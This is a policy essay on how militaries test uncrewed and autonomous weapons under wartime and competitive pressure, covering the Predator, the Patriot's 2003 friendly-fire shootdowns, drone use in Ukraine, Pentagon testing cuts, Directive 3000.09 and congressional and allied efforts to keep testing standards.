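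Global Hawk, a much larger reconnaissance drone that can fly at 65,000 feet, had a similar history. After a year of demonstrations that ended in June 2000, testers called it "potentially" effective. A full operational test can support a much stronger verdict. In 2001 it went to Australia and completed 13 of its 14 planned flights, but company engineers were in the control station every time, and the sensors repeatedly crashed and took about 20 minutes to restart. DOT&E thought these flights were a poor guide to how the standard version would perform for the Air Force. Late that year the deputy defense secretary ordered the program to speed up, and prototypes were soon flying over Afghanistan.

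Later American drones repeated the pattern. In 2003 the Air Force intended to develop the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, more deliberately, with an operational test in 2007 and a decision on full production in 2008. A year later, DOT&E reported that the Air Force planned to buy 23 of 55 Reapers, and field some of them, before that test. In March 2009, DOT&E told Congress that the Reaper was effective at attacking targets, but that it couldn't assess how well the Reaper found them because the radar wasn't ready. Two years later, DOT&E (2011) complained that testing was still going on outside an approved plan. The Army sent two early versions of its Gray Eagle drone to war before finishing the operational test because, according to DOT&E, the defense secretary wanted more surveillance in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army gave the second unit a limited test, which it combined with training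 for the deployment.

In these cases, testing had to fit around the demands of war. Surveillance protects troops, so a wish to save soldiers may explain some of the hurry. But it also helps an army find people to attack, which commanders would want even if they weren't trying to protect their own soldiers.

Skipping tests can delay a weapon. THAAD, an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles at high altitude, failed in its first six attempts to hit a target during the 1990s. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, attributed the failures to an urgent push for a deployable prototype, which had led to an unrealistic schedule and too little ground testing. The failures delayed the program by several years, so a government desperate to protect its soldiers should have wanted those ground tests.

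### Whether an empty cockpit lowered the bar

The Air Force tolerated a crash rate for the Predator that it would hardly have accepted for a crewed aircraft.

| Aircraft | Period | Rate per 100,000 flying hours |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | Five years to 2005 | 14.2 aircraft lost |
| U-2, crewed | Compared over the same period | 3.0 aircraft lost |
| A-10, crewed | Compared over the same period | 1.6 aircraft lost |
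| Predator | Later, with a much busier fleet | about 6.6 accidents |
| All uncrewed Air Force aircraft | Fiscal 2016 | 3.58 serious accidents |
| All uncrewed Air Force aircraft | Fiscal 2023 | 2.91 serious accidents |
| All crewed Air Force aircraft | Fiscal 2023 | 1.18 serious accidents |

The last three figures come from Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). They count accidents that involve a death or very expensive damage, so they aren't strictly comparable with the losses in the first three rows. Still, the gap between uncrewed and crewed aircraft has narrowed. The Predator's loss rate was about nine times the A-10's, while the uncrewed fleet's accident rate in 2023 was two and a half times the crewed fleet's. Some of the improvement must come from newer aircraft replacing the Predator.

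The enemy also caused some of the losses. By early 2002, the Pentagon had acknowledged losing about 20 Predators, and an Air Force official said that most had gone down over enemy territory (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could*). Pictures from high altitude could be poor, so crews flew low, where a slow aircraft is easy to hit. They might have flown higher if someone had been aboard.

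When the Predator's rate was about 6.6, an Air Force officer told reporters that it was unfair to call it high because the fleet was flying roughly ten times as much as a fighter wing (Air & Space Forces Magazine). This defence is weak because a rate per flying hour already accounts for how much the fleet flies. He argued more convincingly that the Predator's rate was falling faster than the F-16's had when that fighter was new.

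The Pentagon had planned for losses. In 1998, DOT&E's *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System* described the drone as "attritable", with each aircraft costing less than $3.5 million. At 14.2 losses per 100,000 hours, losses cost less than $500 per hour flown. Crewed aircraft with the same record would have endangered the lives of their crews about 14 times every 100,000 hours. Having no crew aboard therefore lowered the standard of reliability the Air Force demanded before and during use.

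It is less clear that the Predator's lack of a pilot lowered the standard of testing. DOT&E judged the Predator against the Air Force's written requirements and failed it. The Air Force kept using it, but the military has also skipped tests on crewed aircraft, such as the Osprey. In December 2000 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that weapons outside the largest class of programs were generally reaching troops without adequate testing. The Predator was in the class below the largest, so its modest budget may explain as much as its lack of a pilot. To separate the two, we would need to compare it with a crewed aircraft of similar cost that the Pentagon wanted just as urgently.

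### The Patriot's friendly-fire deaths

By contrast, nobody rushed the Patriot missile system into the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It had been in service since the early 1980s, yet its failures during the invasion killed friendly aircrew. Its software classifies the objects on its radar and, in automatic mode, can engage them under a crew's supervision. American policy might well exempt such a weapon from the senior reviews that most autonomous weapons need, because it is a supervised defence that fires at objects.

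On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator (UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*). The system had mistaken the jet for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence and that no single cause was to blame. American investigators also found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures (DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the transponder appeared to the jet's crew to be working normally, and lists the Patriot's classification criteria, firing doctrine and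 training among the key factors in the accident.

On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that it had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired at it.

The Patriot's failure rate is much higher when measured per engagement than per friendly flight. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Nine were successes against ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, a failure rate of 18%. But the Defense Science Board (2005) points out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. By the formula for clean trials given earlier, a tester would need around 61,500 friendly flights without an error to rule out a rate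 that high with 95% confidence, far more than any peacetime trial could include.

Tests had already found the fault behind the failure. Hawley, a US Army researcher, reports that a series of operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles. DOT&E also reported that in a spring 2000 test of the newest version, the system misidentified some objects, fired at debris and failed to engage some threatening missiles. The Army changed the software that September to correct some of these problems. But Hawley found that developers never fully dealt with misclassification and that the crews' training didn't cover it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes but never tested whether they could. In the Tornado's case, they had less than ten seconds to do so.

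By early 2002 the new Patriot missile had hit five of its six ballistic-missile targets and all three of its cruise-missile targets. These results are good evidence that the missile could hit what it was aimed at, but such tests don't establish whether the system will aim at the right thing when many friendly aircraft are nearby. DOT&E had also asked for trials nearer the limits of the missile's performance, because all of those flights had taken place in the conditions that suited it best.

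Hawley argues that the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. Their training consisted largely of drills. In 2003 they faced only nine hostile ballistic missiles among tens of thousands of friendly flights, and the software, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to those conditions. The electronic identification system was also known to be weak. The Army reported in a briefing that year that such methods had "low reliability" (Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003)), and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed a fault that had appeared in many exercises.

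After the deaths, commanders banned crews from using the fully automatic mode and told pilots to use a more reliable, unencrypted identification signal (Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*). The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training. The Army revised the software and tried out a larger command centre, so that firing decisions would no longer rest with two people in a van. In a 2006 test of these changes, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still far too common. Hawley partly blames poor training of the test unit. In its request to release the new software, the Army mostly ignored the human problems.

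CNAS (2017) later treated these incidents as a warning for autonomous weapons because human and machine failures had combined to cause them. The American military reacted much faster when two aircraft were shot down than it had to years of Predator crashes, as we would expect from the earlier calculation of testing times. But it had known about the Patriot's weakness and did not address it until people died. A government that is very sensitive to such deaths may still fail to act on a test report that predicts them.

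### Fielding in Ukraine and Russia

Since 2022 Ukraine and Russia have put new uncrewed weapons into use far faster than the Predator's managers ever did. Most of these aren't autonomous weapons in the strict sense. Pilots fly the small attack drones through a video link, and the most common additions are software for navigation and terminal guidance. Navigation software can compare the camera's view with stored maps when satellite signals are jammed. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and the software steers the drone through the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the link. American policy would usually class such a drone as semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target.

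Russia and Ukraine have both experimented with more autonomy. Ukrainian officials reported in 2025 that they had found commercial AI processors in the wreckage of some Russian drones, which might have let the drones recognise targets by themselves. But the processors are weak evidence of what their software did or how well it worked.

Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, describes the role of autonomy as growing but still uneven (2026, in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*). In some of his examples, armies work hard to keep a human in control. Russia used the Starlink satellite network to fly long-range drones with live video until Ukraine restricted this in February 2026. Russia has also been especially active in using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. Jamming is a strong reason to want autonomy, but an army can also respond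 to it with fibre-optic drones, which have no targeting software to test.

Ukraine and Russia organise weapons development differently. Hundreds of Ukrainian firms and volunteer groups make drones, often in direct contact with the units that fly them, and some combat formations do their own research and development. The Ukrainian government has also simplified formal approval during the war and lets units buy some equipment directly. A crew can therefore report a fault to the maker and receive a modified drone without waiting for a national trial. In Russia, the state plays the dominant role in choosing, producing and scaling up new weapons. A central buyer could in principle insist on longer trials, but it could also send one flawed design to the whole front. Zagorodnyuk describes the battlefield as a place where both countries experiment continuously.

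Failure rates are harder to establish. Crews and outside analysts have often reported that a large share of small attack drones, in some places more than half, never reach a target. Jamming, weather, faulty parts and inexperienced pilots all contribute, so a figure from one part of the front may be wrong for another. Much less is publicly known about how often software steers a drone into the wrong vehicle or person, which these reports do not cover.

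Russia and Ukraine both field weapons quickly and correct them in use. Ukraine reportedly made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025, and Russia has sent almost a thousand long-range drones in a single night. If tolerance for casualties decided how much testing a state demanded, we might expect the two to behave differently, because Russia has sacrificed soldiers freely, while Ukraine, whose public also accepts heavy losses, has fewer people to lose. Their similarity gives some support to the view that threat and usefulness matter more than attitudes to casualties, but not strong support, because nobody has published comparable figures for how long each side tests, and either could be slower than it appears.

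Zagorodnyuk says that a shortage of infantry pushed Ukraine to adopt uncrewed systems faster. This motive differs from casualty aversion, although both make each surviving soldier more valuable.

Ukraine's ground robots are the best example of machines that actually replace soldiers. They carry supplies, scout and sometimes attack, and crews have used them to evacuate the wounded. Drones watch the last few kilometres of road behind the front, so driving ammunition forward is very dangerous, and sending a robot instead protects the driver immediately. Most of these robots have a remote operator.

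Evacuation robots need far more testing before use than supply robots. If a supply robot gets stuck in the mud, the army loses a cheap vehicle and some ammunition, so it can reasonably learn by using the robot in the field. But if an evacuation robot breaks down in the open, the wounded soldier on it may die.

Pressure to keep up with a rival is a third possible cause of haste. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) cites this war as an example of competitive pressure, in which both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones despite international talks on governing such weapons. But increased production doesn't show that the drones were tested less, and a country fighting off an invasion would want millions of them whatever the invader was building.

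A rival affects testing more directly by making weapons obsolete. Suppose the enemy takes six months to learn how to jam a new drone. A three-month trial would use up half of the drone's useful life, and after a six-month trial the army would be certifying a drone that no longer works. These numbers are invented, but crews on both sides are familiar with frequent changes in jamming. In that situation even a very careful army would shorten its trials, even if it didn't know the enemy's testing standards.

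### The Gauntlet contests

The United States has tried to get some of this speed without a front line of its own. Through its Drone Dominance Program, it aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, mostly cheap ones that destroy themselves when they attack. Military operators fly rival companies' drones in contests called Gauntlets, and the Pentagon then orders from the best performers.

The first contest took place in Georgia in early 2026 and led to orders for about 30,000 drones. The second was in Colorado that summer. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies. One part covered long-range strikes and the other close-quarters fighting. The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners and hold another contest in October for drones that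 drop bombs.

Companies probably improved between the contests, but the figures may overstate the large improvement that officials reported. All 11 models that flew the long-distance trial reached 15 km, while only 24% of drones had reached 10 km in the first contest. The 24% appears to be a share of individual drones, whereas the later result counts models, and a model might qualify if only one of several drones reached 15 km.

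The contests are better than choosing drones from manufacturers' descriptions alone. Soldiers fly the drones, as in operational testing, and a company that loses can return with a better one. But the contests average about 81 flights per model, which is few for the size of the purchase. Even if a model completed 81 flights without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 3.6% at 95% confidence, which would mean over 2,000 failures among 60,000 drones.

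This testing may be good enough for drones whose failures destroy only the airframe. Officials announced results for range, price and rank, but not a rate of attacks on the wrong target. That rate would be the most important figure if the Pentagon later added targeting software to the same airframes.

Casualty aversion doesn't explain the contests very well either. The Pentagon started them when it had no front line to defend, and it wanted drones in the large numbers that other armies already had. Its soldiers might need the drones in a future war, but a rival's stockpile is the more immediate pressure.

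### Whether combat counts as testing

A commander in Ukraine could reasonably object that no American test range is as demanding as the front. A range can only imitate an enemy trying to defeat the drone, tired operators, and jamming that changes without notice. Combat also involves far more flights than any trial could. With millions of drones in use, a fault that occurs once in 50,000 flights will occur many times a year.

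But an army can learn from a fault only if it notices it. If an army uses a weapon *n* times without hearing of a particular failure, and it would notice a share *r* of such failures, it can rule out at 95% confidence only failure rates above about 3/(*nr*). Suppose it has launched 10,000 drones and heard of no mistaken attacks on its own troops or on civilians behind enemy lines. If it would notice every attack on its own troops, it can conclude with that confidence that their rate is below about 0.03%. If it would hear of only one in twenty mistaken attacks on those civilians, their rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 attacks.

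A drone often destroys the evidence of why its attack failed. It may lose its video link shortly before impact and then explode, so the crew can't tell whether the software chose badly, the enemy used a decoy or a motor failed. Software updates also limit what can be learned from many launches. If engineers change the targeting software every two weeks, 10,000 launches over a year are split among about 26 versions, with an average of fewer than 400 launches each. Results from different versions can be combined only if the updates didn't change the relevant behaviour.

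Users also adapt to a weapon's faults, as they did with the Predator. This is sensible in a war, but it means a good combat record may cover only the jobs that commanders trusted the weapon to do. The record is a poor guide when they give the weapon a new job. The Patriot's 1991 record, for example, was a dangerous guide for crews working under crowded skies in 2003.

Some failures may harm countries that aren't in the war. In September 2025, nineteen Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and several NATO members had to send aircraft. Poland called the incursion deliberate, while Belarus suggested that jamming had thrown drones off course. If the incursion was an error, it is the kind of shared harm that the race argument depends on. NATO had to decide how to react without waiting for either government to prove its explanation, and a test report showing how the drones behaved under jamming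 would have been useful to everyone.

How strongly war pushes states towards untested AI remains uncertain. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that time pressure and scarce resources could lead armies in smaller wars to put speed ahead of safety, but that militaries' preference for reliable, predictable systems discourages this. They call the risk plausible but highly conditional. They are more confident that wars spread military technology, and they describe how China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are already exchanging knowledge.

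Other states can learn from combat without losing any of their own soldiers. An army that buys a drone with a good record in Ukraine has evidence of how well the drone works under Russian jamming. The army would still have to find out how the drone's software behaves in its own terrain and around civilians whose cars and clothes look different from those in the training data.

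## Whether testing rules have survived competition

The main American rule on testing autonomous weapons has changed much less than the office that checks the tests. Directive 3000.09, which requires realistic testing and two rounds of senior review, dates from 2012 and was apparently still in force in late 2026. By then the Pentagon had halved the staff of its independent testing office, proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds and taken its reports off the public internet.

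### Why the rule lasted until 2025

The directive began as a precaution, with the stated aim of making failures that could lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. Pentagon policy calls for officials to renew, revise or cancel such directives about every ten years, so a revision was due around the end of 2022 regardless of what rivals were doing.

When the Pentagon revised its rules on autonomous weapons in January 2023, China had been investing in military AI for years, and Russia and Ukraine were fighting a war with heavy use of drones. If competition quickly wore down testing rules, the revision was an obvious chance to relax them. The Pentagon softened some wording but kept the testing requirement and both reviews. That August, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to counter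 China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. She said the Pentagon would keep to its existing approach to responsible AI while doing so.

Congress meanwhile made it harder for the Pentagon to abandon its directive on autonomous weapons unnoticed. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes requirements in three of the annual National Defense Authorization Acts. The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. The act for 2026 requires written notice within 30 days whenever officials waive the directive. The notice must include the reason, the weapon and the expected length of the waiver.

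These laws require officials to explain a waiver but don't stop them from granting one. The Pentagon doesn't have to send a new notice if it extends a waiver beyond the expected date, so a short exception could last for years without anyone in Congress looking at it again. The same act orders a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, but the framework isn't due until June 2027, and Congress set no performance thresholds for it. Assessments are compulsory only for systems with at least 500 users a year, so a weapon with a few hundred trained operators could be exempt.

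### Fewer testers and less public evidence

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office, DOT&E, to shrink from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request proposed a two-thirds cut to the office, according to the Arms Control Association. By August 2026 the office had removed every public report from its website (Terrill 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

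Outsiders know from those reports that the Predator failed its operational test, and that the Patriot's software was misidentifying objects three years before the system killed three friendly airmen. Without them, voters will find it harder to learn that a fatal malfunction was foreseeable, and foreign governments will find it harder to judge how careful the United States is. In the race models, that uncertainty can itself lead states to rush.

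The Pentagon also changed its AI policy. In his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that an AI system does something its makers didn't intend. The memo covers military AI in general and doesn't set a testing standard for weapons, but an official deciding whether to wait for another trial would know that Hegseth preferred to move faster.

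In the summer Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In a speech on September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to combine buying drones and robots with using them in combat (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A November 30 memo set targets of January 7 for choosing the command's first commander and October 2027 for beginning operations. According to the memo, the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass the necessary law.

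The command could improve testing, since engineers who work beside the troops hear about faults sooner. It could also weaken testing, because the people who want a weapon quickly would have more say over whether it is ready. The independent office was supposed to solve this problem in 1983, when Congress took the final judgement on major weapons away from the services buying them. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission, which is about building uncrewed weapons rapidly, cheaply and in large numbers, and doesn't mention testing.

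### Whether the directive is still in force

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) contends that the January memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. But on June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, which would make little sense if the memo had already cancelled the directive or its central requirement. The Arms Control Association, writing after the order, also treats the human-judgment requirement as established policy.

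The strategy memo seems to have changed officials' priorities without repealing the formal directive. Human Rights Watch may still be right about the memo's practical effect.

The 90 days ended on September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. We can't be certain, because the law requires the Pentagon to report a change to congressional committees but not to the public.

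### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, a supplier whose Claude models the Pentagon was using on classified networks, also tried to set a limit. It refused to license them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Hiebert, 2026), the company said it would maintain its refusal on weapons until its models could ensure that such weapons wouldn't misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use", arguing that the law and its own policies already govern weapons and that a private company shouldn't have a veto over lawful military decisions.

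On February 27 Hegseth directed that Anthropic be labelled a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI the same day. OpenAI's national security chief defended the deal by saying that it kept the company's models in the cloud. Autonomous weapons have to run their software on board, so the models could not go directly into them. If that limit holds, the two companies may have differed less about weapons than the quarrel suggests.

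Anthropic's objection was partly about reliability, so we can read it as a demand for more evidence before use. Its dispute with the Pentagon shows that one careful supplier can achieve little when the buyer has alternatives. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University whom Hiebert quotes, thinks rewarding the first company to cross an ethical line "starts a race to the bottom". This race is between companies in one country and can happen without a foreign rival. The Pentagon could reply that a company able to withdraw its software during a war is also a risk to soldiers.

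### The reasons officials gave

When American officials cut testing or pushed for speed, they mostly gave reasons other than saving soldiers' lives. This counts against the idea that loss-averse states hurry in order to save their soldiers.

| Decision | Reasons officials gave |
|---|---|
| Staff cut at the testing office, May 2025 | Duplicated work, slow delivery of weapons, savings of over $300 million a year |
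| AI strategy memo, January 2026 | Speed, dominance in military AI, bureaucratic barriers |
| Order to update the directive, June 2026 | Fast-changing AI, respect for the chain of command |
| Further cuts at the testing office, 2026 | Savings |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, September 2026 | Ukraine's lesson about adapting quickly, future military dominance |
| Memo on defences against drones, November 2026 | Protection against drones, an end to "self-imposed restrictions" |

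Only the November memo comes close to an argument from casualties. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that under the memo, officials are to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". This corresponds to the harm from waiting in the earlier calculation of testing times. That calculation also includes the harm from failures, and an official who records only the harm from waiting will tend to approve weapons too soon. But the memo deals mainly with unauthorised drones over American bases, many of which seem to be spying, and with weapons that shoot at objects. American policy already treated many such defences more leniently than weapons that search for people.

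People who did talk about deaths generally cited them as a reason for more testing. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, objected to the missing reports, saying that publishing them helps get faults fixed "so service members are not harmed or killed". Anthropic mentioned the risk to friendly soldiers, and Senator Gallego's June letter warned of friendly fire.

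Stated reasons can hide motives, though. An official who promises to deliver weapons faster "to the warfighter" may well be thinking of the soldiers who will die without them. Critics of an administration also have a reason to bring up dead soldiers, since few criticisms are more damaging. So the record is decent evidence of which arguments officials expected to persuade people, but weaker evidence of their motives.

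The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites the threat from "increasingly aligned adversaries" (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) to justify its recommendations, and criticizes the United States for being slow to buy new technology and learn from recent wars. This is the fear of falling behind that Scharre warned about. However, the committee discusses how fast rivals build and adapt, and doesn't argue that the United States should test less because China or Russia does.

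The timing suggests that rivalry alone did not cause the changes. China was already a serious competitor in 2023, when the Pentagon kept its rule and had a fully staffed testing office. The large changes came after January 2025, under an administration that was also cutting staff and regulations in departments with no military rival. Public tolerance for casualties can't easily explain the changes either, because nothing suggests that it shifted much in those two years. The change of government brought in officials who wanted to use rivalry as an argument for speed.

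### The attempt to write the rules into law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the defence act for 2027 that would have turned the directive's review process into law, so that only Congress, and not a defence secretary, could change it. The draft would also set criteria for verification, validation and testing, and would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Weapons would have to let operators supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. A repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

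These records would help armies learn why a drone went wrong in combat when its explosion has destroyed the evidence. A repository of near misses would be even more useful, because near misses are more common than deaths and leave witnesses.

The committee wanted more autonomous weapons, under rules that a single official couldn't drop. The draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists sections on an alternative pathway for testing some programs and on a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. The Republican majority accepted text that largely followed a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, so the rules had support from both parties.

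Coons's bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would have the Pentagon sort autonomous weapons by how much human judgment is needed to reduce risks to the lives of its own personnel and civilians. A separate Senate bill, Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would require DOT&E to publish its standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons, with benchmarks for reliability and for how well people and machines work together. The committee included substantial parts of Kelly's bill in its draft. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a Georgian professor, told the Small Wars Journal (2026) that the effort came from concern that the United States would be legally and ethically exposed if autonomous weapons killed civilians with no clear human decision-maker. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects the effort to the Anthropic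 dispute, and the two explanations could both be true.

Basumallik and colleagues point out that the draft does not mention the directive's waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive if the draft became law. The draft also gives new duties to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut to a third of its former level. A legal duty to test "realistically" would have little effect without money to build the range or fly the trials.

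The House's milder version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, and would require procedures to identify the commanders who authorise, supervise and stop each use of force. The House passed its defence bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, but an attempt to bring the Senate bill to the floor failed 50–46, according to POGO (2026), a watchdog group. POGO expected negotiators to work from the House bill and the committee's draft. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the two as separate texts in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to keep strong rules in the final act in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

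The act had not become law at the start of December. The Washington Sun reported on December 3 that lawmakers were still arguing about the bill's chip export provisions. The American rule therefore still depended on a directive that the president had ordered the Pentagon to rewrite.

### Britain, Germany and China

Britain's 2022 policy rejects weapons that identify and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added detailed rules on making military AI dependable (JSP 936). They require project teams to assess risks throughout a system's life and to send the riskiest uses to senior officials or ministers. In 2025 a strategic defence review called for far more uncrewed and expendable weapons, largely because of what had happened in Ukraine. There is no clear sign that Britain relaxed its AI rules to get them. But the rules, like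 the American directive, leave much to the judgement of the officials who apply them, and Britain publishes little about individual weapons.

Germany kept its flight certification rule at unusually high expense when it cancelled the Euro Hawk drone in 2013. Euro Hawk was a version of Global Hawk, which the Americans had rushed to Afghanistan. Germany had already spent more than half a billion euros on it, and cancelled largely because certifying it to fly in European airspace would have cost hundreds of millions more. The rule protects people on the ground and in other aircraft, and doesn't cover how a weapon chooses its targets. Germany was also at little risk of attack in 2013, so keeping the rule cost it money but didn't cause it to lose any battles.

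Germany also has the clearest case of officials citing soldiers' lives to argue for a new weapon. For years its defence ministers wanted to arm the country's drones to protect troops abroad, but the Social Democrats withheld their support. The coalition agreement of 2021 accepted that armed drones could help protect soldiers, and parliament approved the weapons in April 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The same agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely outside human control. Concern for soldiers therefore helped persuade Germany to accept a remotely piloted weapon, but did not lead it to drop its objection to full autonomy.

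Germany is much closer to the Russian army than the United States is, yet the United States has pulled back further from independent testing. This is some evidence against the view that threat determines how much a state tests, and fits better with the view that institutions and the people running them matter. However, neither Britain nor Germany has fielded autonomous weapons on the scale that the Pentagon plans, so their testing rules have been under less pressure.

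China's rules are much harder to assess. In 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but they defined these so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. For example, a weapon counted only if nobody could stop it once it had started. In 2022 China's Central Military Commission put new regulations on equipment testing into force. Official summaries describe performance tests, then operational tests, then assessment in service, an order that looks much like the American one. The summaries omit how many trials a weapon needs, who can waive them and how often a weapon fails.

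According to Hiebert, Georgetown University researchers examined thousands of the Chinese military's requests to suppliers since 2022 and found prototypes of AI that would steer uncrewed combat vehicles and identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. The researchers suggest that one motive is distrust of senior officers, many of whom Xi Jinping has purged. That supports Horowitz's argument about autocrats but has little to do with tolerance for casualties. None of this evidence shows whether China tests autonomous weapons less than the United States does.

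### Whether strict standards can spread

Standards don't always fall to the level of the least careful competitor. In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", named after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers wanted to sell in California, so they built cleaner cars. Once they had paid to do so, they had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere and some reason to support them.

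European rules have changed the design of an American drone, although the Pentagon had not asked for the change. General Atomics, which made the Predator, developed the later MQ-9B to meet NATO's airworthiness standard, so that European governments would let it fly in ordinary airspace. Britain bought the aircraft, and the British military aviation regulator certified it in 2025. Other buyers, including Belgium, India and Taiwan, chose the same basic design.

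The effect depends on whether a manufacturer finds it cheaper to make one version or two. Testing ought to favour one version because it is largely a fixed cost. Once a company has tested its targeting software for a careful buyer, it can sell the same software to everyone else at no extra cost. But selling only the tested version means delaying sales until the trials end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping a separate, less tested version on sale would cost the company €5 million, and that the careful buyer's trials take six months. If other customers would bring in €500,000 of profit a month during the trials, making them wait costs €3 million, so the company sells everyone the tested version. If a war raises that profit to €5 million a month, waiting costs €30 million, so the company sells them the less tested version first.

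The California effect should be strongest in peacetime, which is also when armies have time to test. It also depends on large buyers being strict. The United States spends far more on weapons than any of its allies, and if it stops asking for evidence from trials, companies lose much of their reason to produce it. The effect also constrains companies rather than armies, so a state that doesn't care about the standard can buy from someone else, as many buyers of Turkish and Chinese drones have done, or build its own weapons, as Russia and China mostly do.

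Allies can impose standards by refusing to fight beside weapons they don't trust. In 2003, an American Patriot battery mistakenly shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew. Because one member's accidents can kill another's troops, each member of an alliance has a reason to ask for the others' test results. NATO has agreed on principles for using AI responsibly, including reliability and the ability to switch a system off. It also publishes technical standards, but each member decides whether to adopt them.

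These bind members only as far as members want to operate together. A country that ignores them may be unable to fly its drones in allied airspace or over allied troops, which is a real penalty for a small country that never expects to fight alone. The penalty is weak for the United States, because its allies need its forces more than it needs theirs. But those allies control bases and airspace, and could make access depend on evidence of testing.

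The Senate's proposed repository of incident data would be national, but allies could pool such records. Suppose five armies each use the same drone 600 times and record no mistaken attacks. Each army could rule out only failure rates above about 0.5%, at 95% confidence, using the formula for clean trials. Their combined 3,000 uses would rule out rates above about 0.1%. If the armies would notice and report only half of any mistakes, that limit rises to 0.2%.

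A member of a pool for sharing failure data could hide its own failures and still learn from everyone else's. It would gain a little, and the incomplete data would give the other members false confidence. Civil aviation has largely overcome this problem because an airliner's wreckage is hard to hide and international rules require an investigation. Armies have a stronger reason for secrecy, because enemies could use a published list of the situations in which a weapon fails to defeat it. Armies would therefore probably share such data only with close allies, and rivals would not benefit.

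In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than fifty states have endorsed. China and Russia have not joined. The declaration calls for rigorous testing within clearly defined uses throughout a system's life, and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It is not legally binding and has no inspectors, so a signatory that quietly cut its trials would lose nothing unless someone found out.

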